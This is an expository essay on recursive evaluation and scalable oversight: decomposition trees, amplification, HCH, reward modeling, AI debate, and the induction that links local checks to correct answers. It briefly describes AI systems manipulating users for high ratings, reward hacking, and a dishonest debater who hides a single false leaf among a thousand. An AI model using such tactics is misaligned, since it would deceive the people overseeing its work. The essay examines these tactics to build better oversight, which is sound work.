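# When correct steps guarantee a correct answer in recursive evaluation

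## Recursive evaluation and the appeal of local checks

Recursive evaluation is a way to judge an answer that is too large or too hard for one person to judge as a whole. The evaluator splits the question into smaller ones, and splits those again where necessary, until somebody can settle each one directly. The evaluator then uses the small answers to settle the larger questions and finally the original one. Auditors have long worked roughly like this. AI safety researchers adopted the method in the second half of the 2010s because they wanted people to be able to supervise computer systems whose work no single person can check, an aim they call scalable oversight.

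*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such work. An AI system carries out a research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper with its code. The project involves many decisions that could reasonably have gone another way. It is also subject to unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then building the paper around the most surprising one. If the system broke this rule, an expert who reads only the finished paper may not be able to tell. But a competent programmer can look at the code and see how many subgroups it analyzed.

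Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform it nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's performance. One of their examples is setting economic policy. People could wait to see how the economy does, but that takes years, so in practice they settle for something easier to measure. Using such a measure to train a machine is risky, because a system that learns to maximize users' reported satisfaction may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Splitting the evaluation into smaller parts offers a way to keep judging the real goal instead of an easier substitute.

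### A budget figure as a tree

Suppose a town's report puts the cost of renovating its library at $61,400, and a councillor wants to know whether the figure is right. The councillor might split the question like this, with the answers in brackets:

- Is the report's figure of $61,400 right? (Yes)
  - What did the building work cost? ($42,000)
  - What did the furniture cost? ($12,900)
    - What did the chairs cost? ($2,400)
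    - What did the tables cost? ($3,500)
    - What did the shelves cost? ($7,000)
    - Did the town buy any other furniture? (No)
  - What did the books cost? ($6,500)
  - Did the project have any other costs? (No)

The questions form a decomposition tree, with the top question as the root. A question that the councillor splits is a parent, and its subquestions are its children, so the furniture question is a child of the root and the parent of four other questions. A leaf is a question that someone answers directly, here by reading an invoice or a ledger. A step is the move from the children's answers to the parent's answer. This tree has seven leaves and two steps. One step adds up the furniture, and the other adds up the project and compares the sum with the report. A judge is a person or model that checks a leaf or a step.

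A step is locally sound if it yields the correct parent answer whenever all the children's answers are correct. Li and colleagues require the same of what they call a one-step aggregator, a procedure that takes a problem, its subproblems and an answer to each, and returns an answer to the problem. The procedure may also refuse a split, for instance because the split's validity is hard to verify. The definition sets no requirement for cases where a child's answer is wrong, so if the chairs really cost $2,700, the parent's answer will be wrong even though the addition is correct.

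### Four schemes that use the tree

The idea came into AI safety through four closely related proposals, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published between 2016 and 2018.

Iterated amplification trains a model on answers that a person produces with the model's own help. The person receives a question, thinks of useful subquestions, puts each one to a copy of the model, and composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to give the composed answer directly. At first its replies are random, so it can learn only from questions that the person can answer unaided. Once it handles those, the person can use its help on slightly harder ones, so each round adds a level to the tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, in which one branch goes from total cost to construction cost and then to a search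 for comparable projects and what they cost. Their experiments used five much simpler algorithmic puzzles. One was to apply a reshuffling of 64 items many times over, where a question about 2*k* applications splits into two questions about *k*. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls for help with splitting, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

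HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the same tree without the training. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which Paul Christiano first posted in January 2016, describes a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, with no fixed limit on depth. Christiano offered this as the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment". A reader of the post explained how HCH might prove a theorem. Hugh cannot prove it but sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each. The copy working on A sees that it needs three smaller lemmas, and a copy further down finds a short proof of one of them and sends the proof back up.

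Recursive reward modeling uses the tree to score behavior. In ordinary reward modeling, a user gives feedback on what an agent does, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose that agents trained on easier tasks should help when the user cannot judge the behavior. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user doesn't want to read thousands of drafts, so assistant agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, and the user scores the novel using their reports. The user also trains each assistant by reward modeling, on a narrower task than writing the novel. Leike and colleagues add that the split must be exhaustive, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.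 The library budget met this condition with its two "any other" questions. They propose that one agent should suggest the split and another should look for what it leaves out.

Debate uses the tree without writing it all out. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, each trying to win. One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first 2<sup>20</sup> numbers, a little over a million. She must also state the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half, Bob points again, and after twenty rounds a single number remains. Apart from some arithmetic, the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. In an interview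 on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described one debater as having the tree in its head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. This works only if Bob is good enough to find the flaw. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they leave it to experiment to determine whether this is true in any given setting.

Both the trees and the schemes are now in practical use or close to it. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes a script that launches subagents, each of which can launch its own, down to a depth that the operator sets. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model breaks an instruction into small constraints, and software then proves from the bottom up whether another agent complied with them. Debate is now also a training method, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward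 Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that it makes models less likely to exploit the weaknesses of the judge that scores them.

### Whether such trees exist

All four schemes rely on the factored cognition hypothesis, the conjecture that hard questions have decomposition trees in which a person can judge every piece. The name comes from the research non-profit Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* describes the idea as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks.

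Nobody knows how far the hypothesis holds. In a comment on the HCH post, a reader asked what a tree could achieve if it had ten levels, with ten subquestions per person and a day's thought for each. Christiano guessed that it could roughly start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Someone who solves a hard exercise halfway through a textbook has usually spent weeks learning the concepts it requires, and it is unclear how people who each see one fragment for a short time could replace those weeks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts the recursive summarizing of whole books, done in 2021, as an early success, but warns that some tasks do not divide naturally and that subtasks can lose the context they need.

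*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing schemes assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece of a larger question, which may not hold in AI safety research. One piece might be how relevant a certain experiment is to whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the larger question. The paper still considers splitting useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but leaves open whether this is true of safety research.

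The hypothesis is about whether a suitable tree exists. The induction is about whether correct pieces make a correct whole once somebody has produced a tree. Some question about general relativity may have no usable tree, but that would cast no doubt on the library's tree. A person may also be able to judge every piece of a tree and find each one correct, even though the pieces together don't answer the root question. The induction takes the tree and the correctness of its pieces as given, and leaves open where the tree came from.

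### What a local check saves

To check a step, a judge reads one parent and its children. In the library example, the judge of the root's step needs the four answers directly below and can ignore the chairs. This saves little reading there, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the tree. If every question is split into ten, six levels down, the tree has a million leaves and 111,111 parents, and the judge of any one step still reads only eleven questions with their answers. The total work does not shrink, since somebody or something has to check every leaf and every step, but each judge has to understand less, and many judges can work at once.

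A judge may even be able to check a step without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The dispute narrows to a single inference: a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and left adjoints are unique, so there is only one such object. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can see that the conclusion follows, provided the debaters agree on the premises. Irving and colleagues find this uncomfortable and expect readers to as well. They ask whether people are good at checking inferences that contain words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that merely looks logical.

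Debate also reduces the total work, since the judge follows only one path through the tree. Li and colleagues calculate how much checking is needed when the opponent has to pick the path partly by chance. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are false, and Bob has a better than one in four chance of hitting one at random. If the tree has three levels of such splits, a single run reaches a false leaf with a probability of at least 1/64, and 300 runs would all miss it less than one time in a hundred. The full tree has 970,299 leaves. This advantage disappears if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, because one false assertion is then enough to overturn it and Bob may have to check all 50. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Alice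 loses if she relies on a split that fragile.

All of these savings depend on a link between the small checks and the large answer. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if mistakes do not build up from one agent to the next, one could argue that the whole hierarchy is sound by induction, the way mathematicians prove a statement about all the natural numbers. In a finite decomposition tree, the induction runs from the leaves to the root. If every leaf's answer is correct and every step turns correct children's answers into a correct parent's answer, then the root's answer is correct.

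## The induction from leaves to root

The proof of this statement uses the height of a question in its tree. A leaf has height 0, and a parent's height is one more than the largest height among its children. In the library tree, the chairs question has height 0, the furniture question has height 1 and the root has height 2.

A smaller tree is enough to show the whole argument. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. To count the primes up to 20, an evaluator can cut the range in half:

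- How many primes are there from 1 to 20? (8)
  - How many are there from 1 to 10? (4)
    - Which numbers from 1 to 10 are prime? (2, 3, 5, 7)
  - How many are there from 11 to 20? (4)
    - Which numbers from 11 to 20 are prime? (11, 13, 17, 19)

The two lists are the leaves, and a judge can check them by dividing. Apart from 1, every number up to 20 that is not prime has a divisor between 2 and 4, so the judge only needs to try 2 and 3. In the upper half, 2 divides 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and 3 divides 15, which leaves the four numbers on the list. If the lists are correct, the answers at height 1 are correct, because those steps only count the entries. If the counts are correct, the sum at height 2 is correct, because every number from 1 to 20 lies in exactly one half. The answer 8 is therefore correct.

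### The condition on a step

Li and colleagues state the condition for yes-or-no questions. Let L(*x*) be the correct answer to a question *x*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone splits *x* into *q* subquestions, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>q</sub>, and proposes the answers *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>q</sub>. A one-step aggregator M takes the question, the subquestions and the proposed answers. It may reject the split, and then it does so whatever the answers are. If it accepts the split, it returns 0 or 1 for every possible list of answers, and it satisfies this condition:

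M(*x*, *y*, *z*) = L(*x*) whenever *z*<sub>i</sub> = L(*y*<sub>i</sub>) for every *i* from 1 to *q*.

One such aggregator returns yes only if the answer to every subquestion is yes. Another returns the majority answer. Li and colleagues give every parent the same number of children and put all the leaves at the same level, but the induction works without either restriction. It also works for answers that are numbers or lists, as in the prime tree.

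The condition is weak because it restricts M only when every subquestion is answered correctly. With 99 subquestions, that is one of 2<sup>99</sup> possible lists of answers. A procedure that ignored the subquestions and returned the right answer to *x* would satisfy it. Li and colleagues therefore add that M should be simple, that all parties should agree on it in advance, and that people should be able to verify easily that it meets the condition. To verify this for the procedure that ignores its subquestions, people would already have to know the answer to *x*. In practice, a judge has to see that the step would work whatever the correct answers to the subquestions turned out to be, which is easy when the step adds up two halves of a range.

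The condition is also stricter than some evaluators need. For example, the claim that there are 8 primes up to 20 can be split into the claims that 5 of them are in the lower half and 3 in the upper half. The step returns yes if both claims are true and no otherwise. The parent follows from these children, since 5 and 3 make 8. But both children are false, so even when they are answered correctly, the step returns no for a parent that is true. The split fails Li and colleagues' condition, which requires the step to get false claims right as well as true ones.

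Avoiding false acceptances requires only one direction of the implication, from correct children to a correct parent. *Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides long research tasks among AI agents. The paper assumes that if every child's result meets its requirements, and a separate check on how the results fit together passes, then the combined result meets the parent's requirements. If a child's result fails, the assumption implies nothing about the parent. The paper calls this assumption one of the easiest to leave out when building such a system, because finishing every subtask looks so much like finishing the task.

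### The proof

Suppose that every leaf's answer is correct, that every step is locally sound, and that each parent's answer is the one its step returns.

1. Every question in the tree has a height, which is a finite whole number.
2. A question of height 0 is a leaf, so by assumption it has the correct answer.
3. Take any parent, and suppose that every question of smaller height has the correct answer.
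4. Each of the parent's children has a smaller height, so the step receives correct answers.
5. The step is locally sound, so it returns the correct answer to the parent.
6. Line 2 settles height 0. Lines 3 to 5 then settle height 1, height 2 and so on up to the root, so the root's answer is correct.

Line 3 has to cover all smaller heights, because the children of one parent can differ in height. The root of the library tree, for example, takes the cost of building work from a leaf and the cost of furniture from a question of height 1.

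Apart from the correctness of the leaves, the proof uses four assumptions:

- *Finite height* (line 1). Every path down the tree reaches a leaf after finitely many steps, so the heights exist and the argument has somewhere to start.
- *Well-posed questions* (line 2, and every later line that mentions "the correct answer"). Each question has exactly one correct answer in the form that its parent needs.
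- *One reading per question at both levels* (line 4). The judge who answers a question and the step that uses the answer understand the question in the same way. If the judge of the lower list counted 1 as a prime and the step above did not, the judge's correct answer would be a wrong one for the step.
- *Entailing steps* (line 5). The parent's answer cannot be wrong if the children's answers are right.

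Two of these are implicit in Li and colleagues' notation. Their L is a function that assigns one answer to every string of symbols, so every question has exactly one correct answer, and the same string has the same answer wherever it occurs in the tree. Questions in ordinary language don't come with such a function, so an evaluator who uses them has to ensure both properties some other way.

The proof also doesn't explain why the leaves should be correct. Li and colleagues define a leaf as a question that a single human judgment settles correctly. Wong and colleagues assume that the check on each leaf never passes a wrong result. In the prime tree, dividing by 2 and 3 establishes that the leaves are correct.

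### Shared subquestions

The proof doesn't require each question to have only one parent. Both lists of primes depend on knowing which divisors to try, and an evaluator could make this a separate question, "Which divisors is it enough to try for numbers up to 20?" The question is answered once, and both lists use the answer, 2 and 3. The diagram is then a finite graph without loops, meaning that no downward path returns to a question it has already passed. Every question still has a height. The shared question has height 0, the lists move up to height 1, the counts to 2 and the root to 3, and lines 2 to 6 apply as before. Wong and colleagues prove their version of the theorem for graphs of this kind, using the same measure, which they call rank.

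One subquestion may also depend on the answer to another, as in Christiano and colleagues' reshuffling puzzle. To find out where an item ends up after 2*k* reshuffles, one first asks where it is after *k*, and then where an item in that position will be after *k* more. The second question can't be written until the first has been answered. If the first answer is wrong, the second question is about the wrong position, and even a correct answer to it is of no use. The induction still works because a correct first answer ensures that the second question is the right one.

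### The same argument in a debate

Debate uses the contrapositive of the theorem. Suppose the root's answer is wrong although every step is locally sound. Then at least one of the root's children has a wrong answer, because correct answers from all of them would have produced a correct one at the root. The same holds for that child if it has children, so a chain of wrong answers leads from the root down to a wrong leaf.

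In the prime-counting debate, Bob follows such a chain each time he points to a wrong half. To prove that their protocol can catch a false claim, Li and colleagues repeat this step at each level and estimate how likely Bob is to pick a wrong child.

Bob doesn't have to repair the wrong answers, so the judge may learn that a total is wrong without learning the right one.

### Two conventions for a correct step

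A judge who marks the steps of an argument needs a rule for the steps that come after a mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model solving *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, then makes a second mistake when it clears the denominators, getting 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 instead of 5*x* = 9*x* − 21. It solves that equation correctly and gets *x* = 5, but the solution to the original equation is *x* = 14.

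Under one convention, a step is correct if it is valid given its inputs, and the last step counts as correct. School examiners follow it when they give "error carried forward" marks for sound working that uses a wrong number from an earlier part of the question. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) applies it to language models. The model lists the premises that each step needs, and the checker receives only the step and those premises.

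The stricter convention counts a step as wrong whenever it builds on an earlier error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Hard2Verify* to mark 200 AI-written solutions to problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. They rule out "error carried forward" because contestants get full marks only if the entire solution is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) likewise treats every step after an error as inheriting it, unless a later step corrects it.

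Other researchers distinguish the two kinds of failure. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call a mistake in the step itself a native error, and a valid step that relies on a false premise an accumulation error. In the algebra example, the first two steps contain native errors and the third is an accumulation error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a mixed rule, under which a step that only restates an earlier error can still count as correct, but a step that builds on it cannot. If a model reports a dog's bark that is not on the recording and then chooses an answer because of it, both steps count as wrong.

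The induction needs correct leaves as well as steps that are valid given their inputs, because a tree of valid steps can still carry an error from a leaf to the root. The stricter convention leaves the induction with nothing to prove, because a judge would have to examine the whole tree and know that everything below the root is correct before marking the root's step as correct. Checking one parent with its children saves work only because the judge of that step can leave the children's correctness to someone else.

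In a tree with correct leaves and valid steps, every step counts as correct under both conventions. In a chain of reasoning, the conventions can differ only on steps after the first error. Pandit and colleagues' annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps as wrong, or 42 percent. Some of these may be valid steps that rest on earlier mistakes, so the share of steps with a mistake of their own could be considerably lower. The choice of convention doesn't affect whether a whole solution counts as correct, and by that measure the results were much worse. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

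Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking a step only against its premises also made language models 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors. A checker by You and colleagues goes further and uses local checks to reach strict verdicts. It goes through the steps in order and accepts as premises only claims that have already passed. The conclusion *x* = 5 then fails, because the equation it came from is no longer available as a premise. The checker follows the order of the induction and, like the induction, takes the starting claims as given.

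### What does not follow from the theorem

A root can be correct even when the tree below it contains errors. If the lower list of primes leaves out 2 and the upper list wrongly includes 15, the counts are 3 and 5, and the sum is still 8. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such lucky results into six types. In one example, the solver simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, which happens to give the correct value of 1/4. In another, the solver finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks only for the absolute value.

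Mang and colleagues then tested several leading models of 2025 on 32 problems, chosen because a small model had answered them correctly at least once, but only ever by faulty reasoning. GPT-5 reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning in 4 of 29 cases, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Because of how the problems were chosen, these rates are higher than one should expect on ordinary problems. Luck probably doesn't fully explain how faulty reasoning reaches correct answers. Some of the small model's solutions jumped to the correct result without deriving it, which the paper calls "miracle steps". When the model had to answer the same problems immediately, with no reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates 83 percent of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model partly remembers answers from its training data. If so, the answer at the root comes from outside the tree,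 and its correctness is poor evidence that the steps would work on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

A single false leaf voids the guarantee. If 15 is the only mistake in the lists, the root's answer is 9. A false leaf does not always make the root wrong, since two errors can cancel out. How often it makes the root wrong depends on how sensitive the steps are to a change in one answer.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a suitable tree exists. Li and colleagues likewise prove only that an honest Alice can always win their debate if some tree meets their conditions and she can work out its splits and answers. Wong and colleagues point out that the root can also stay unresolved because nobody manages to certify a correct leaf. They consider this outcome safer in mathematics and science than forcing every open case into a yes or a no. Failing to complete a tree therefore doesn't show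 that the root's answer is wrong.

### Induction over training rounds

AI safety researchers also use the word "induction" for an argument about the models A[0], A[1] and so on that iterated amplification produces. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Paul Christiano's proposal, Amplify(H, A[0]) stands for a human overseer, H, working with copies of the first model, and Distill stands for training the next model on the results. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* defines A[n+1] in general as Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])). The hope is that A[0] is aligned with H's values and that both operations preserve alignment, in which case every later model is aligned too.

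The argument has the same form, with A[0] replacing the leaves and a training round replacing a step. But correctness means the same thing at every height of a tree, while good behavior in a weak model may not carry over to a strong one. A model may be harmless only because it lacks the power to do damage. Suppose nobody has taught the models to limit their electricity use, and each uses ten times as much as the one before. If A[0] uses 1 watt, the first few models will seem unobjectionable, but A[10] will use 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten nuclear reactors supply. One remedy is to count a model as aligned only if it also judges its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned in this same sense. The induction then works, but it requires showing that A[0] has this much stronger property.

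The tree theorem covers only the amplification part of a round. If the copies of A[n] answer H's subquestions correctly and H combines their answers by a locally sound step, the amplified system's answer is correct. During distillation, A[n+1] may still fail to learn that answer, or learn it with small errors. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* treats the success of distillation as mainly an empirical matter.

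## Whether the parent really follows from its children

The guarantee that a locally sound step gives rests on entailment. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. Premises that only make a conclusion more likely support it but do not entail it. In the library example, the prices of the chairs, tables and shelves, together with the fact that the town bought no other furniture, entail that the furniture cost $12,900. If the town's accountant got the last ten reports right, that only supports the same figure, because the accountant may have made a mistake this time.

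An evaluator who wants to test for entailment can easily measure support by mistake. Suppose the evaluator asks a judge, "Assuming the subclaims are true, how likely is the claim?" An answer of 95 percent means only that the support is strong. To test for entailment, the evaluator has to ask whether the claim could be false even if all the subclaims were true. Any such possibility, however rare, is enough to reject the step.

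### Two likely steps to a false answer

Strong support at every step may seem nearly as good as entailment, but it can lead to an answer that is certainly false. Suppose the library has 2,000 books on its ground floor, and readers can borrow 1,900 of them. It also has 100 reference books, which nobody may borrow, and 95 of these are on the ground floor. Somebody answers a question about an atlas like this:

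- Can readers borrow the atlas? (Yes)
  - Is the atlas on the ground floor? (Yes)
    - Is the atlas a reference book? (Yes)

The leaf is correct. The lower step is right for 95 percent of reference books, and the upper step is right for 95 percent of the books on the ground floor. Multiplying the two gives just over 90 percent, but the chance that readers can borrow the atlas is zero, because it is a reference book.

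The multiplication uses the wrong number for the upper step. Let A mean that a book is a reference book, B that it is on the ground floor, and C that readers can borrow it. The chance of both B and C, given A, is P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). The judge of the upper step saw only B and so gave P(C | B), which is 95 percent, instead of P(C | A and B), which is 0.

Entailment doesn't have this weakness. If being on the ground floor entailed that readers can borrow a book, no other fact about the atlas could change the answer. A judge can therefore check an entailing step locally, without looking at the rest of the tree. Checking a supporting step requires the rest of the tree, because a fact elsewhere in it may cancel the support. Probabilities that take such facts into account can limit the risk of a wrong root but not eliminate it.

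### How steps fall short

In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT break down proposed answers to science and trivia questions into two or three premises each. Four of the researchers then rated from 1 to 5 how well each set of premises established the answer. Only 27 percent of about 1,000 sets received a 4 or a 5. The models date from 2023, so current ones may well do better.

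The ratings also differ from a test of entailment. An unnecessary premise lowers the score, although it cannot stop a conclusion from following, and a step can score 4 despite a small gap that an ordinary reader wouldn't mind. Weir and colleagues chose this looser standard because people tend to accept incomplete explanations and disagree about how much may be missing. Even with more than 30 listed conditions to apply, the raters agreed on only 79 percent of the splits before discussing them. Agreement was 70 and 61 percent in two earlier collections, where people were simply asked whether the reasoning goes wrong.

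One split in the study left out a premise. The claim was that the 2005 film *Remedy* featured Frank Vincent, an actor from *The Sopranos* and several mob movies by the director Ralph De Vito. The premises were that Vincent appeared in *Remedy*, that he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies, and that De Vito directed several mob movies. All three premises could be true even if Vincent never appeared in a mob movie that De Vito directed.

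Such gaps are easy to overlook, because a reader who finds the conclusion plausible fills them in. *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, gives the example of a model that drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language models acting as judges accepted it. *C2-Faith* (2026) examines how the model o4-mini judged steps that the researchers had tampered with. The model apparently checked steps less closely when they sounded routine. Those it wrongly accepted were more likely to contain procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", and it was better at catching the change in steps with fractions, roots and other concrete mathematics.

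A step can also leave out a case. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano imagine a debater who wants to show that a very large number has no prime factors other than itself. The debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor less than X and none greater than X. Read literally, these claims leave out X. The omission is harmless if X is a large even number, for example, since that can't be prime, but the two claims don't establish that X isn't prime.

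Generalizations don't guarantee a conclusion about a particular case because they allow exceptions. Weir and colleagues rejected an argument that Ordos City is in the west of China because it is predominantly rural and such areas are often in the west. They call this a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever holds for a group holds for each member. Reasoning from a sample to the whole has a similar problem. If a judge has checked 50 of 60 invoices and found no mistake, one of the other ten may still be wrong.

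Testimony also supports the parent's answer without guaranteeing it. In Li and colleagues' example of 99 published papers, the 66 that support the claim may share a mistake, so the step satisfies the definition of a one-step aggregator only if the majority is never wrong. An evaluator could instead make the parent "Do most of the papers support the claim?" The count entails the answer to that question, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the papers.

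Overall judgments are particularly hard to split because the quality of a whole often depends on how its parts fit together. For example, two good paragraphs can contradict each other. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested the step from "every fact in this text is accurate" to "this text is accurate". They divided summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell the events in the wrong order. In one story, Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. In the altered version, she goes out with John first, and this seems to have provoked the violence.

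FactScore, which checks each fact separately, scored 50 with GPT-4o mini at telling the accurate texts from the altered ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The same model scored 64 when it judged each text as a whole. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better on whole texts. A stronger model would help FactScore less, since FactScore doesn't check the order of events.

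Leaving things out can have the same effect as reordering them. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among language models, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if many remain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers for when splitting a claim into small facts preserves truth.

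### Adding the missing link as a child

A judge who notices a gap should not fill it silently. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a debater loses at once if the aggregator rejects the proposed split, so the debater has a reason to add whatever the step relies on as another child. For *Remedy*, the extra question would be whether Vincent's mob movies include several by De Vito. Zheng and colleagues repaired fact-by-fact checking in a similar way, by also checking whether the events happened in the order the text gives. Their method did more than 8 percent better than the existing fact-by-fact methods.

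*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that automates the repair. The system translates a model's reasoning into formal logic and lists the unstated premises that the steps need. A language model then judges whether each premise is acceptable. This check is necessary because almost any step becomes valid if the system can add a premise such as "the sky is purple".

An evaluator who can't name the missing link can always add an implication statement as a child: "If the other children's answers are correct, then so is the parent's." For children *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>n</sub> and a parent *p*, it has the form (*c*<sub>1</sub> and … and *c*<sub>n</sub>) → *p*. With this child added, *p* follows trivially. In the atlas example, the implication statement for the upper step is "If the atlas is on the ground floor, readers can borrow it." This is false, so the bad step is now a false child. An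 opponent can dispute it like any other claim, and an evaluator can split it further or give it to someone who knows the library's rules.

Adding the new child moves the difficulty but doesn't reduce it. If all the other children are correct, the implication statement is true exactly when the parent is true. A judge who can assess the implication only by first working out whether the parent is true gets no help from the new child.

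Barnes and Christiano show how a dishonest debater can exploit this. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and A → F. Together these entail F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is true, then A → F is false, and otherwise A is false. The debater defends A in the same way, by picking another uncertain statement B and claiming B → A and (B → A) → A, and uses a third statement, C, to defend A → F. Exactly one of the four claims now at the bottom is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

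After ten rounds, the tree has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. At every step, the children entail their parent. The theorem still holds because one leaf is false, but a judge who checks one leaf at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Li and colleagues prove that, for trees of this shape, a checker that can only ask people about one leaf at a time needs a number of questions proportional to the number of leaves.

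### Carroll's regress

An implication statement turns a doubtful step into a child, but the tree still needs a step from the enlarged set of children to the parent. Someone could demand an implication statement for that step as well. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, describes where this leads. It begins with an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
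- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down with the others. But now Z has to follow from A, B and C, so the Tortoise wants another premise, D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then another, E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), an introduction to the dialogue, reports that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime. Philosophers of logic now regard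 the dialogue as a classic.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference differs from a premise because it permits someone to draw a conclusion rather than stating that something is the case. However many premises Achilles collects, the Tortoise still has to draw the conclusion, and it never will if every rule must first become a premise. An evaluator therefore has to accept at least one rule without listing it among the children. The natural choice is modus ponens, which permits the move from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". In Li and colleagues' debates, the agreed aggregator serves as that unlisted rule.

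Implication statements are still worth using despite the regress, which shows when to stop adding them. For the atlas, the counterpart of C is "If the atlas is on the ground floor, readers can borrow it." This is a claim about the library, and checking it uncovers the mistake. The counterpart of D is "If the atlas is on the ground floor, and if being there means that readers can borrow it, then readers can borrow it." This would be true of any book in any library, so a judge learns nothing by checking it.

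### True claims that suggest a false answer

A gap between children and parent is especially awkward in debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that researchers at OpenAI held in late 2019 about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. The dishonest debater often split the problem wrongly and then made claims that were all true but led to the wrong answer. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

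Suppose Alice wants to defend the wrong answer "It falls", and the bubble is below the surface. She could say that the bubble takes up room under the water, that the air escapes when the ice melts, and that air outside the water takes up no room in it. These statements are all true, and they suggest that the level falls. But the level stays the same, because a floating cube pushes aside its own weight in water, the air adds almost nothing to that weight, and the melted ice fills the space the cube had taken up below the surface.

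If Bob has to dispute one of Alice's claims, he will lose, because none of them is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of misleading implications. To fix it, they add a question to every round about which debater's answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. Bob can choose this question and argue that Alice's claims don't settle what happens to the water level. The earlier rules already let debaters object to the overall structure of an argument. They also let both debaters build their own case, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack.

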